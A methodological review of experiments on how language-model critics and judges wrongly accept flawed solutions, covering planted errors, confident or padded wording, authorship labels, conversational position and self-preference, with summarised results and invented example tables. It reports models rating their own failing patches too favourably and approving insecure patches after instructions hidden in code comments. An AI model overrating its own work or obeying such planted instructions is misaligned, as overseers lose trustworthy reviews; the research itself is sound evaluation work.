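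The size of an error matters as well as the plausibility of its result. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that models often miss localised errors in nearly correct solutions. Across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, and more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones.

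A small change can produce an implausible answer. Deleting the decimal point, for example, turns a shirt's price from $96.00 into an implausible $9,600. An experimenter should record both how much of the solution the error affects and how plausible the final answer is. Plausibility can be rated before the experiment by having several other models solve the problem and counting how often they arrive at that wrong answer.

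*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found that critics became more accurate when given explicit judging criteria. The criteria may have helped them know where to look, which would support the inability account, or may have made them stricter. Comparing rejection rates for wrong and correct solutions could distinguish these explanations, which accuracy alone can't do.

### Crossing correctness, tone and length

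Once the error is in place, the experimenter can vary the writing around it. A crossed design includes every combination of the factors, so that the effect of each can be estimated separately. For the shirt problem, the factors could be:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Correctness | "a quarter", $20, $100 / "a fifth", $16, $96 |
| Tone | "so the original price was …" / "so the original price was clearly …" |
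| Added text | None |
| | Padding: "The question gives a sale price of $80 and a discount of 20%. It asks for the price before the discount." |
| | Claims of checking: "I went back over each step of this solution. I checked the calculation and confirmed that the final answer is correct." |

Combining two levels of correctness, two of tone and three of added text gives twelve versions of one problem. The critic again judges each version in a separate session.

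The padding and the claims of checking are both 21 words long, so comparing those two versions shows the effect of the claims separately from the effect of length. To measure the effect of length, the experimenter compares the padded version with the short one. Without the padding, an experimenter who saw more acceptances after adding the claims could not tell whether the critic had responded to the claims or to the extra length.

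A third tone would show whether doubt lowers acceptance as much as confidence raises it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used hedged, neutral and confident wording. It set the tone by changing individual words, using words such as "might" and "possibly" to hedge and "definitely" and "obvious" to sound confident, and checked that the edits did not change the length. It also assigned the tones at random, regardless of the error in the text. Otherwise, wrong solutions might be worded confidently more often, which would give the critic a real reason to distrust confidence.

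#### Why the correct twin needs the same rewrite

Suppose that a critic accepts 15 percentage points more of the wrong solutions after a rewrite. Whether the rewrite made the critic more willing to accept or made the error harder to find depends on what happened to the correct solutions. These invented numbers show the difference:

| Version | Wrong rejected | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
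| Plain, short | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Confident, short | 55% | 11% | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Plain, padded | 55% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Confident wording makes this critic accept more solutions, both correct and wrong, and barely changes its d′, as the surface-cue account predicts. Padding has the same effect on the wrong solutions but none on the correct ones, so d′ falls. The critic most likely missed the error in the longer text, which is a kind of inability. If the experimenter had made these changes only to the wrong solutions, the two results would have looked identical.

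The value of c also rises in the padded version, but only because the midpoint has moved. This is a reason to report both rejection rates alongside d′ and c.

#### When a rewrite changes more than the style

Rewriting a solution can easily change its content, most clearly when the rewrite adds a check. In the correct solution, the sentence "20% off $100 is $80" is true and gives the critic a real reason to accept. In the wrong solution, the matching sentence, "20% off $96 is $80", is a second error that is easier to spot than the first. The claims of checking in the table therefore contain no numbers. Even so, the final claim is true in the correct solution and false in the wrong one, which no wording can avoid if the solution has to include a claim that its answer is right.

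Hedging only the faulty step, as in "The discount may have been a fifth of the sale price", points the critic to the error. It also makes the step less wrong, because the step no longer asserts anything false. It is safer to hedge only the conclusion, or every step equally. Shortening is also risky, since it may delete the faulty step and leave only a wrong answer.

Models don't always follow instructions when rewriting solutions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* gives an example in which GPT-4-Turbo was told to lengthen a solution about the price of a pen by adding redundant phrases, without changing the style. The longer version ended by saying that the price could be "firmly concluded". A judge could be reacting to that version's confidence as much as to its length.

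Fixed sentences like those in the table avoid most of these problems, but they sound artificial. If a model does the rewriting, the experimenter can extract every number and equation before and after the rewrite and discard any version in which they differ. A person who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should also read a sample and say what each rewrite added or removed.

### Claims of having checked

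In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with restaurant recommendations instead of mathematics. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same, varied the claim about how thoroughly the recommendation had been checked, and measured the effect with d′ and c.

Each of the 19 tasks contained a user's request with several criteria that all had to be met, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The critic saw the candidate restaurants, a few excerpts from real Yelp reviews, and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either met every criterion or failed exactly one. In the French example, the wrong choice was too expensive, and a reviewer complained in one of the excerpts about an $80 meal for two.

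The recommendation came with one of four accounts of how the assistant had reached it, which the authors call procedural traces:

- no account at all
- a concise summary in four steps
- a detailed walk through each criterion, with an assessment that the restaurant satisfied it
- the detailed account plus an explicit claim to have re-examined one criterion, which in the wrong recommendations was the violated one

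The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Five critics judged every combination three times: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from Anthropic, Gemma 3 27B from Google, MiniMax M2.5, and Qwen3-Next 80B from Alibaba. This produced 4,560 judgments, 4,551 of them usable.

False acceptance did not rise with the length of the account, which it should have done if claims of checking made critics gullible. The critics rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations with no account and 100% with a detailed one. In 98% of these rejections they named the criterion the restaurant violated, so they were not just rejecting everything.

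The accounts did affect how the critics judged correct recommendations. With unlabelled reviews, Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% when there was the fullest one. The rate rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax and from 37% to 58% for Gemma. The two Claude models went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases too small to distinguish from chance. Over all five critics, false rejection rose from 39% to 60%. The extra text made the critics stricter, with c falling from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

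Much of this strictness came from the unlabelled reviews. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons critics gave for rejecting a correct recommendation were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated that reason and reduced Qwen3-Next's false rejections under the fullest account from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, false rejections rose as the account became more detailed, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next and from 5% to 30% for Gemma. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the critic treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it. A detailed account may draw critics' attention to criteria that the reviews don't cover.

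Qwen3-Next's reported confidence also did not help identify its wrong rejections. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues argue that the critics reacted to the claims of checking, not the length. Their main evidence is that false rejections rose sharply between the concise and the detailed account, then levelled off even though the last account was longer still. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the last account also made the most explicit claim of checking, which had no further effect either. The detailed account is longer than the concise one and also contains more claims of checking, so separating the two effects would require padding the concise account to the same length without adding such claims.

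#### Errors in plain sight

Critics detected the errors almost perfectly in this experiment, but, as the authors state, the review that exposed the error was always on the screen. In the shirt example, this would be like showing the critic a photograph of the old price tag. A critic that sees "$100" on the tag will reject $96 however confidently the solution claims to have checked it. The experiment shows that claims of checking didn't make critics ignore evidence in front of them, but it didn't test critics that had to work out for themselves that something was wrong. That is the usual situation in mathematics, and the one in which false acceptance is common.

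When errors are hidden, a claim that the work was checked might lead the critic to skip a calculation it would otherwise do. It might equally make the critic suspicious, as the accounts seemed to do here. The instructions may have encouraged suspicion, since they told critics that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

Results from image questions suggest that critics can react in the opposite way. Cai and colleagues gave 14 models the same candidate answers with and without an explanation that made the answer sound plausible. A plain explanation lowered the rate at which the models rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and one written as step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. With a plausible explanation attached, a judge accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one. A control text that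 didn't support the answer reversed only 10% of these verdicts, so the extra text alone accounts for a small part of the effect.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one notable difference is that the explanations in the image study gave reasons for the answer, while the accounts in the restaurant study mostly asserted that someone had checked it. A critic that is unsure what a picture shows may rely on a reason, whereas an assertion gives it no new information. An experiment could test this by planting the same hidden error in two solutions of equal length, one with a bad reason for the faulty step and the other with only a claim that the step was checked.

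Tone seems to have mattered less than content in the image study. Explanations written to persuade lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than plain explanations did. In mathematics, by contrast, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive wording led 14 judges to give inflated scores to wrong solutions. To tell whether such wording makes judges more lenient in general or keeps them from noticing the error, an experimenter also needs their scores for correct solutions with the same wording.

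### Length and confidence in comparisons between answers

Most of the evidence on length and tone comes from a different task, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. These results bear only indirectly on the surface-cue account, because a judge may prefer the longer answer and still reject it when asked whether it is correct.

The best-known early tests are in CALM, a set of bias tests that Ye, Wang and colleagues applied to six models as judges in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). In the length test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, one less clear than the other, and then padded the less clear one with redundant text. The share of verdicts that changed after padding ranged from 2% for GPT-4o to 12% for Alibaba's Qwen2. Most of the models almost never changed their verdicts when given the same pair twice, so chance explains little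 of this. But both answers were correct, so the test shows how padding affects a preference for clear writing but not whether it helps an error to pass.

JudgeBiasBench, introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether style can outweigh quality. It starts with pairs of answers to general requests, for which people had already chosen the better answer. To test assertiveness, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the better answer sound less confident and the worse one more confident. To test length, they had it shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged each rewritten pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human choice. That left 291 of 500 pairs for length and 351 of 500 for assertiveness.

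The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite:

| Judge | Length | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B (trained for judging) | 51.2% | 68.4% |
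| Auto-J-13B (trained for judging) | 73.8% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 6.3% |

Length overturned more verdicts than assertiveness did for 15 of the 18 judges in the study. The effects were generally smaller in stronger judges (discussed in the section on critic capability). Prometheus and Auto-J were also affected, even though they were trained to judge.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of style on the best judges, because they count only changes from right to wrong, and a judge that is unsure about a pair may change its verdict at random. Zhou and colleagues also report the changes in the other direction, totaled over all twelve biases they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of only 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504. GPT-3.5 Turbo's losses were clearly not just noise,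 since it went from right to wrong 1,087 times and back only 118 times.

The benchmark may also understate some effects, because its filter removes any pair on which the rewritten style misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and such pairs may well be the ones most likely to mislead other judges. Without the filter, however, some rewrites would have made the worse answer the better one. For example, shortening a good answer can remove a useful detail, and a judge that then prefers the other answer for that reason is not biased.

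Because both answers change at once, the results cannot show whether a judge favored the longer answer or penalized the shorter one. They also cannot show a bias against length, because the extra text was always in the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding would have looked robust, or even accurate.

CALM has the same gap, because its length test padded only the worse answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the test with five models from 2026 and also padded the better answer, which changed more than 5% of verdicts beyond chance for all five. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers, whereas the newer models favored unpadded ones. If that preference carries over to judging single solutions, padding could now make a critic more likely to reject a solution, whether it is wrong or correct.

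## Hiding or changing who wrote the solution

To test the authorship account, an experimenter leaves the solution alone and changes what the critic can tell about who wrote it.

In the shirt problem, three clues could show a critic that the $96 solution is its own. The prompt might include the sentence "You wrote this solution", the solution might appear in the conversation as the critic's earlier reply instead of in a user message, or the writing style might match the critic's own. In ordinary use, these clues appear together. When someone asks a chatbot for the original price and then asks "Are you sure about your answer?", the answer is in the chatbot's own turn and style, and the word "your" attributes it to the chatbot. If the chatbot stands by $96, any of these clues could be responsible, or it may just have made the same mistake again.

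### Changing one clue at a time

Labels are the easiest clue to change. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models a question with a proposed answer and varied a single line, which attributed the answer to the model itself ("You provided this candidate answer"), to another assistant, or to an undisclosed source. Every other character stayed the same. The undisclosed version is worth including because a gap between the other two could mean that the critic goes easy on itself or that it is hard on others. The labels should also be false as often as they are true. If only the critic's own solutions carry the label "you", then the label, the style and any shared mistakes all change together. (A label such as "a professor wrote this" tests deference to experts, which comes up with preference training.)

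The experimenter can change who appears to have written a solution by changing its position in the conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or the model, and the same solution can go in either kind of turn. Writing text into the model's turn is called prefilling, and it makes a solution look like the critic's own work without any statement about authorship. Many commercial models don't allow prefilling.

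Style is harder to test, because changing it also changes the text. The experimenter can give the same solution to two critics, the model that wrote it and a model that didn't. Another option is to keep the same critic and replace its own solution with another model's solution that makes the same mistake. A third is to paraphrase the solution, but as with changes of tone, this may alter the content.

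Some combinations are hard to make believable. In the computer-use tests of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the researchers placed a harmful action in the model's own turn. Some models refused to accept that they had taken the action, and the researchers left those cases out. Experimenters should count such refusals, because critics that detect the deception may differ from those that don't.

As with any rewrite, the experimenter must make the same change to the correct twin, to distinguish a shift in the critic's threshold for accepting solutions from a loss of its ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

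### What a label does

Model names carry reputations, so showing them to a critic is a poor way to test whether it favours itself. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write short blog posts on the same ten titles, one post per title. The three models then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: without names, with the true names, and with two different sets of false names. They voted for the best post on each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

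Without names, each model gave its own posts between 45% and 50% of its votes. Showing the true names raised the share of votes Claude gave its own posts from 47% to 60%, but cut the share Gemini gave its own from 45% to 11%. When Gemini's posts carried Claude's name instead, Gemini gave them 51% of its votes. Claude gave its own posts only 18% when they carried Gemini's name. The scores moved in the same directions as the votes, but by at most 12 percentage points, while the votes moved by up to 50.

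Saraf and colleagues write that under one set of false names the models favoured text they believed to be their own. That doesn't fit Gemini, which favoured its own posts much more under Claude's name than under its own. A simpler explanation is that all three models had learned to favour the name "Claude" and disfavour the name "Gemini". Ten titles are also too few to estimate reliably how large such effects usually are.

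In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both reputation and style as influences on the judges' scores. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no selection contained any of its author's own prose. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

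Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Much of this was deserved, since some models made better selections and nearly every judge scored those highly. The advantage was 0.003 of a point after the researchers adjusted for each model's selection quality and each judge's strictness, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one another model's, and showed each selection to the judge under both labels: "your own selection" and "another language model". The label moved the average score by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference:

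| True author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, than they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Without the unlabelled condition, these three patterns would have looked like the same bias.

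When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the label "your own" raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Neither story ingredients nor research proposals have an answer key, so the experiment shows that labels shift opinions about quality, but not that a critic will accept a false calculation because of its label.

#### The same label on wrong answers

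Satla and Nagaraj come closest to testing that. They gave 41 model versions 60 multiple-choice reasoning questions, on topics such as dates and the order of objects, along with proposed answers, some of which were wrong. In one request the model rated the proposed answer from 1 to 7, and in another it gave a final answer, either keeping the proposed one or replacing it.

Models still replaced wrong answers that were labelled as coming from "you". Three groups of models reached the right answer 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points more often when the wrong answer was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another assistant's, but none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The largest group rated wrong answers 0.10 points out of 7 higher when they were labelled as its own, while the other two groups showed smaller differences, one in each direction. A shift that small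 would change a verdict only for solutions very close to the critic's cutoff.

In the largest group, models corrected wrong answers slightly less often when the prompt attributed them to "you" (1.4 points less) or "another assistant" (1.7 points less) than when it didn't disclose a source. If this small effect is real, it has little to do with models favouring their own answers.

The test was easy, though. The researchers picked each wrong answer from the other options without regard to plausibility and gave no reasoning to support it. In one question, a meeting had moved to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924" and the task was to give today's date. The proposed answer was September 17. A critic that can work out the date has little need to consider who proposed that answer. In an earlier set of tests by the same researchers, models corrected every wrong answer in the main comparison under both labels,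 which left no room for a label to make a difference. A better test would put the labels on complete solutions with plausible errors, such as the one that ends in $96.

A small pilot in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) also found almost no effect, this time on whether models accept corrections. Two models accepted 44.3% of good fixes when told the draft was "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of the same fixes when told another model wrote it.

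### What position does

Moving a solution from the user's message to the model's own turn has much larger effects, partly because it changes more than the apparent author.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In the first version, the user gives a question with a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the second, the user asks only the question, and the model continues from a turn that already contains "The answer is 3". The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school-mathematics solutions with a planted reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that language models made on their own.

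The score, which Tsui calls the blind spot, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each position:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot was 64.5% over 14 open models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Because the score is a ratio, a model that rarely recovers from errors in either position can have a large blind spot even if the difference in accuracy is small.

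Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. So inability does not explain why the models missed many of these errors, since they could find them once prompted to look. Models trained to reason at length, which often write "Wait" unprompted, had small or negative blind spots. Tsui found that words such as "wait", "but" and "however" were almost absent from the datasets commonly used for supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples rich in self-correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

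It is less clear how this result applies to critics, because the experiment measures whether a model volunteers a correction, while a critic is explicitly told to look for errors. When "The answer is 3" is in the model's own turn, the model is in the middle of answering, and nobody has asked it to check anything. When the statement is in a user message, the model is expected to respond to it. Tsui acknowledges that the speaker and the place in the conversation change together, and claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

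The benchmark also contains only errors, so it doesn't test whether "Wait" leads a model to abandon correct answers too. If it does, the word would have changed the model's threshold for rejecting an answer more than its ability to find errors. An experimenter could check by adding "Wait" after the correct $100 solution.

#### Asking the model to check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong intermediate step in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit the reasoning so far and identify any mistakes. In some versions they also repeated the wrong step, character for character, in a message from the user, in the output of a calculator tool, or in a block presented as stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, mostly with 30 problems each, and chose problems on which the model had let the error pass without being asked for an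 audit.

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the outside positions significantly increased how often the model named the wrong step and rejected it. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B did so 17% of the time when the step appeared only in its own reasoning and 70% when the step also appeared in the memory block. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, so seeing the step twice explains only a small part of the increase. Wrapping the step in plain tags that didn't suggest who had said it raised the rate to 40%, so some of the increase did come from setting the step apart.

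Final answers changed much less, because the models often worked out the right value without commenting on the wrong one. In the shirt problem, a critic might calculate $100 but never say that the solution's $96 is wrong. This would count as a success if the test recorded only the critic's own answer, but might not if it recorded the verdict.

In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, position did change the final answer. The model adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3% of the time when it came from outside. Adding an instruction to treat the memory as true without checking it raised adoption from 3% to 70%, even though the claim stayed in the same position. A test that changes a solution's position therefore has to keep the wording around it fixed.

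#### Models that review their own code

The strongest evidence that position can affect a critic's verdict comes from *Self-Attribution Bias*, which studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers collected scores for risky actions. They also asked models to fix real software bugs and then rate the fix (a "patch") for correctness, and used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked.

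The models rated patches in three settings. The area under the ROC curve was 0.99 when the patch appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model wrote the patch and the user asked for a rating in the next turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Given one working and one failing patch, the model would rank them the wrong way round about 1 time in 100 in the fresh conversation and 11 times in 100 in the same reply. These figures come from one coding test and are not an average over all ten models.

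Raising every patch's rating equally would not have lowered the area, because the area doesn't depend on a cutoff. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups closer together. A team that raised the passing score to compensate would also reject more working patches.

In a related test, the researchers hid instructions in code comments, which led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches appeared as the models' own work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias in its ratings of harmful code.

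Telling a model that it had written a patch, with the patch still in the user's message, had little effect. Average scores under "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" and no statement at all were typically within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Labels also had little effect in Satla and Nagaraj's experiment, although they can matter more when quality is a matter of taste, as in story selection.

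#### Why fixed examples can miss the effect

Developers usually test a critic on a stored set of solutions that other models or people wrote, which is convenient because every critic judges the same material. But the area stayed at 0.99 when the researchers placed another model's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's own turn, and when a model saw its own patches in a fresh conversation. It fell only when the model's own patch appeared in the model's own turn.

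A developer could therefore test a coding agent's self-review on stored patches, with the same prompt the agent will see in use, and get 0.99. The figure would be nearer 0.9 in use, when the agent reviews patches it has just written. To find this out in advance, the developer has to let the agent write its own patches and then have it rate each one twice, once in the conversation where it wrote the patch and once in a fresh conversation. Shared errors can't explain a difference between the two ratings, because any mistake the model would repeat is present both times.

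It isn't clear why the combination matters. The researchers suspect that models somehow recognise their own answers, and that a stored patch from another model doesn't look like something they would have written. But the effect doesn't always require the model's own work, because some models also gave lower risk scores to harmful computer actions that the researchers had written and placed in the models' turns. Tsui's planted errors weren't the models' own either, but those models were in the middle of an answer and hadn't been asked to judge it.

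Genuine authorship doesn't always produce a bias either. After its pilot with labels, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* compared models that had written a draft earlier in the conversation with fresh sessions that had not. The four models showed little or no tendency to resist good fixes to their own drafts. But accepting a specific fix may be easier than noticing that something needs fixing.

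An easy way to try to reduce the effect of a solution's position in the conversation is to review all work in a new session, where it arrives as outside input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but does not directly measure whether it removes the blind spot. *Self-Attribution Bias* gives better evidence that it should help, at least with code.

### What style does

Removing names and starting a fresh session doesn't change the writing itself. Chae and colleagues summarise two explanations, both from 2024 papers, of why a judge might prefer its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues proposed self-recognition, because models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity, meaning that a judge prefers text it can easily predict, which its own text usually is, even if it can't identify the author.

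A judge that relies on familiarity should favour another model's text if it finds that text as predictable as its own, whereas a judge that relies on self-recognition should not. Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled test counts against familiarity, because judges did not favour their own selections even though each model's selections followed a distinctive pattern. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But familiarity in Wataoka's sense concerns how predictable the text is, and the models in this test were selecting from sentences that humans or other models had already written. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a judge treats a solution written in its own prose.

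Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style instead. They showed judges two answers to the same question, one of them the judge's own, and replaced a few words with synonyms. This reduced the judges' preference for their own answers. But when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers, the preference came back. Mahbub and Feng suggest that models can recognise their own writing at several levels, including its meaning. Alternatively, with fewer differences in style, the judge may have chosen the answer whose reasoning it agreed with.

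#### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Both interpretations assume that the judge really did favour its own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues tested that assumption with the swap of wrong answers that the first section described. The judge first chooses between its own wrong answer and a better answer from a second model. It then chooses between that better answer and a third model's wrong answer to the same question. The self-preference is the difference:

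self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a self-preference of 20.0 points. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such preference, giving its own wrong answers 28.3% and other models' wrong answers 30.4%.

In 44% of the experiments, the swap left no self-preference, or the judge slightly favoured the other model's mistakes. About a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained overall, concentrated in certain models and tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the larger Qwen2.5 models still showed 13 to 19 points of self-preference, and Llama 3.3 70B showed 23.

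The swap also casts doubt on whether disguising style removes self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension set-up with three judges, which had apparent self-preferences of 30, 34 and 35 points. After the swap, the first two were below zero and the third was 6.5. If a judge has no real preference for its own answers, replacing a few words with synonyms can't remove one, and the edits may have affected its guesses in some other way.

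The judge might appear to favour itself only because the other model's wrong answer is a more obvious mistake. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and got similar but less precise results. An experiment on critics should plan this comparison from the start. If the critic and another model both arrive at $96 by adding 20% of the sale price, any difference in how often the critic accepts their solutions must come from the writing or from chance.

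Without such a control, counts of how often a judge prefers its own work are hard to interpret. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, the model Opus ranked 52% of competing conversations below its own, and 88% after its own conversations improved. Yet outside judges gave Opus's conversations higher scores than Opus did. The study also has a better measure, which compares how judges rank their own conversations with how outside judges rank the same ones. On that measure, the judges favoured themselves on average, but some of the gap could arise because they value the same qualities they aim for when they write.

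### Which results concern false acceptance

Much of this research never asks a critic whether a solution is correct. The table shows what each of the main experiments measured.

| Experiment | What changed | What the model did | Was there wrong work to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | Model names | Voted for and scored blog posts | No |
| Chae and colleagues | "Your own" or "another language model" | Scored story selections and proposals | No |
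| Satla and Nagaraj | "You" or "another assistant" | Rated, kept or replaced an answer | Yes, and correct answers too |
| Tsui | Position | Corrected an error or carried on | Yes, but no correct answers |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | Position | Named a wrong step or let it pass | Yes, but no correct steps |
| *Self-Attribution Bias* (code correctness) | Position, with the model's own patches | Scored patches for correctness | Yes, and working patches too |
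| Roytburg and colleagues | Whose wrong answer | Chose between two answers | Yes, but always next to a better answer |

Only two of these experiments tested both wrong and correct work, one answer at a time. In one, a label naming the author made almost no difference to whether models replaced wrong answers. In the other, models were worse at telling failing patches from working ones when the patch appeared in their own turn. This suggests that reviewing work in the conversation that produced it is a greater risk for false acceptances than an author label in the prompt. The evidence that labels matter little is weaker for solutions whose quality is partly a matter of opinion, such as the clarity of a proof.

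The results on style are only partial evidence about false acceptance. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a better one has made a mistake, but it had to pick one of the two. If it saw each answer alone, it might reject its own or accept both. To test false acceptance with the swap, an experimenter would show the critic one wrong solution at a time, its own or another model's, and ask whether the solution is correct.

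A fully blind test, with a fresh session, no names and paraphrased solutions, would not stop a critic from missing errors that it would make itself. Tsui also tested models on mistakes that they had actually made and left uncorrected. Even when these mistakes appeared in a user's message, as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest were surely beyond the models' ability, and others may have been mistakes that they would repeat on any attempt. Jin and colleagues found that critics accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh session with the author hidden.

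## Crossing generators and critics from different model families

A critic may accept 80% of its own wrong solutions because it is biased towards them, because it accepts 80% of everyone's wrong solutions, or because the errors in its solutions are so hard to spot that any critic would miss them. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can have every critic judge wrong solutions from every generator. The critics see each solution in a fresh session without an author's name, so labels and conversational position cannot affect the result.

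### Reading the matrix

The table shows invented false-acceptance rates for four models, each serving as both generator and critic. A1 and A2 belong to the same family, and B and C are unrelated to them and to each other.

| Critic | A1's errors | A2's errors | B's errors | C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 67% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| A2 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| B | 67% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
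| C | 33% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

B is a permissive critic. It accepts half of the wrong solutions even from A2 and C, so its whole row is high (a row effect). A1's errors are hard to spot, so B and C both accept its wrong solutions more often than A2's, even though neither critic is related to A1 (a column effect). Column effects can be large. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Some of that gap could also be a family effect, because Qwen3-32B and the critic come from the same developer, and a single row can't separate the two effects.

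All four critics have the same bias towards their own errors, but the diagonal, where each critic judges its own errors, is misleading when read alone. It makes B look the most biased, at 80%, and C the least, at 50%. A2 seems to treat its own errors and A1's alike only because A1's are harder to spot.

The bias shows up in the odds, which are acceptances divided by rejections. A rate of 80% means odds of 4, 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 0.25. Take only B and C, multiply the odds in the two cells where a model judges itself, and divide by the odds in the two cells where it judges the other:

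(4 × 1) ÷ (1 × 0.25) = 16

B's permissiveness raises one number in the numerator and one in the denominator, so it cancels. C's strictness and the difficulty of each generator's errors cancel in the same way. This leaves the product of the two own-error effects, here 4 × 4 = 16. Effects of 2 and 8 would give the same product, so separating them takes a matrix with more than two models.

The same calculation can isolate a family effect. With A1 and C as critics and A2 and B as generators, it gives (0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.25 × 0.25) = 2, so being from the same family doubles the odds of acceptance. With real data, a logistic regression fits all the cells at once, using a term for each critic, each generator, and each kind of relationship.

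As in the earlier designs, the experimenter also needs correct solutions to distinguish a critic's leniency towards its own work from a failure to find the errors in it. Here, the correct solutions go in a second matrix.

### Same family and different family

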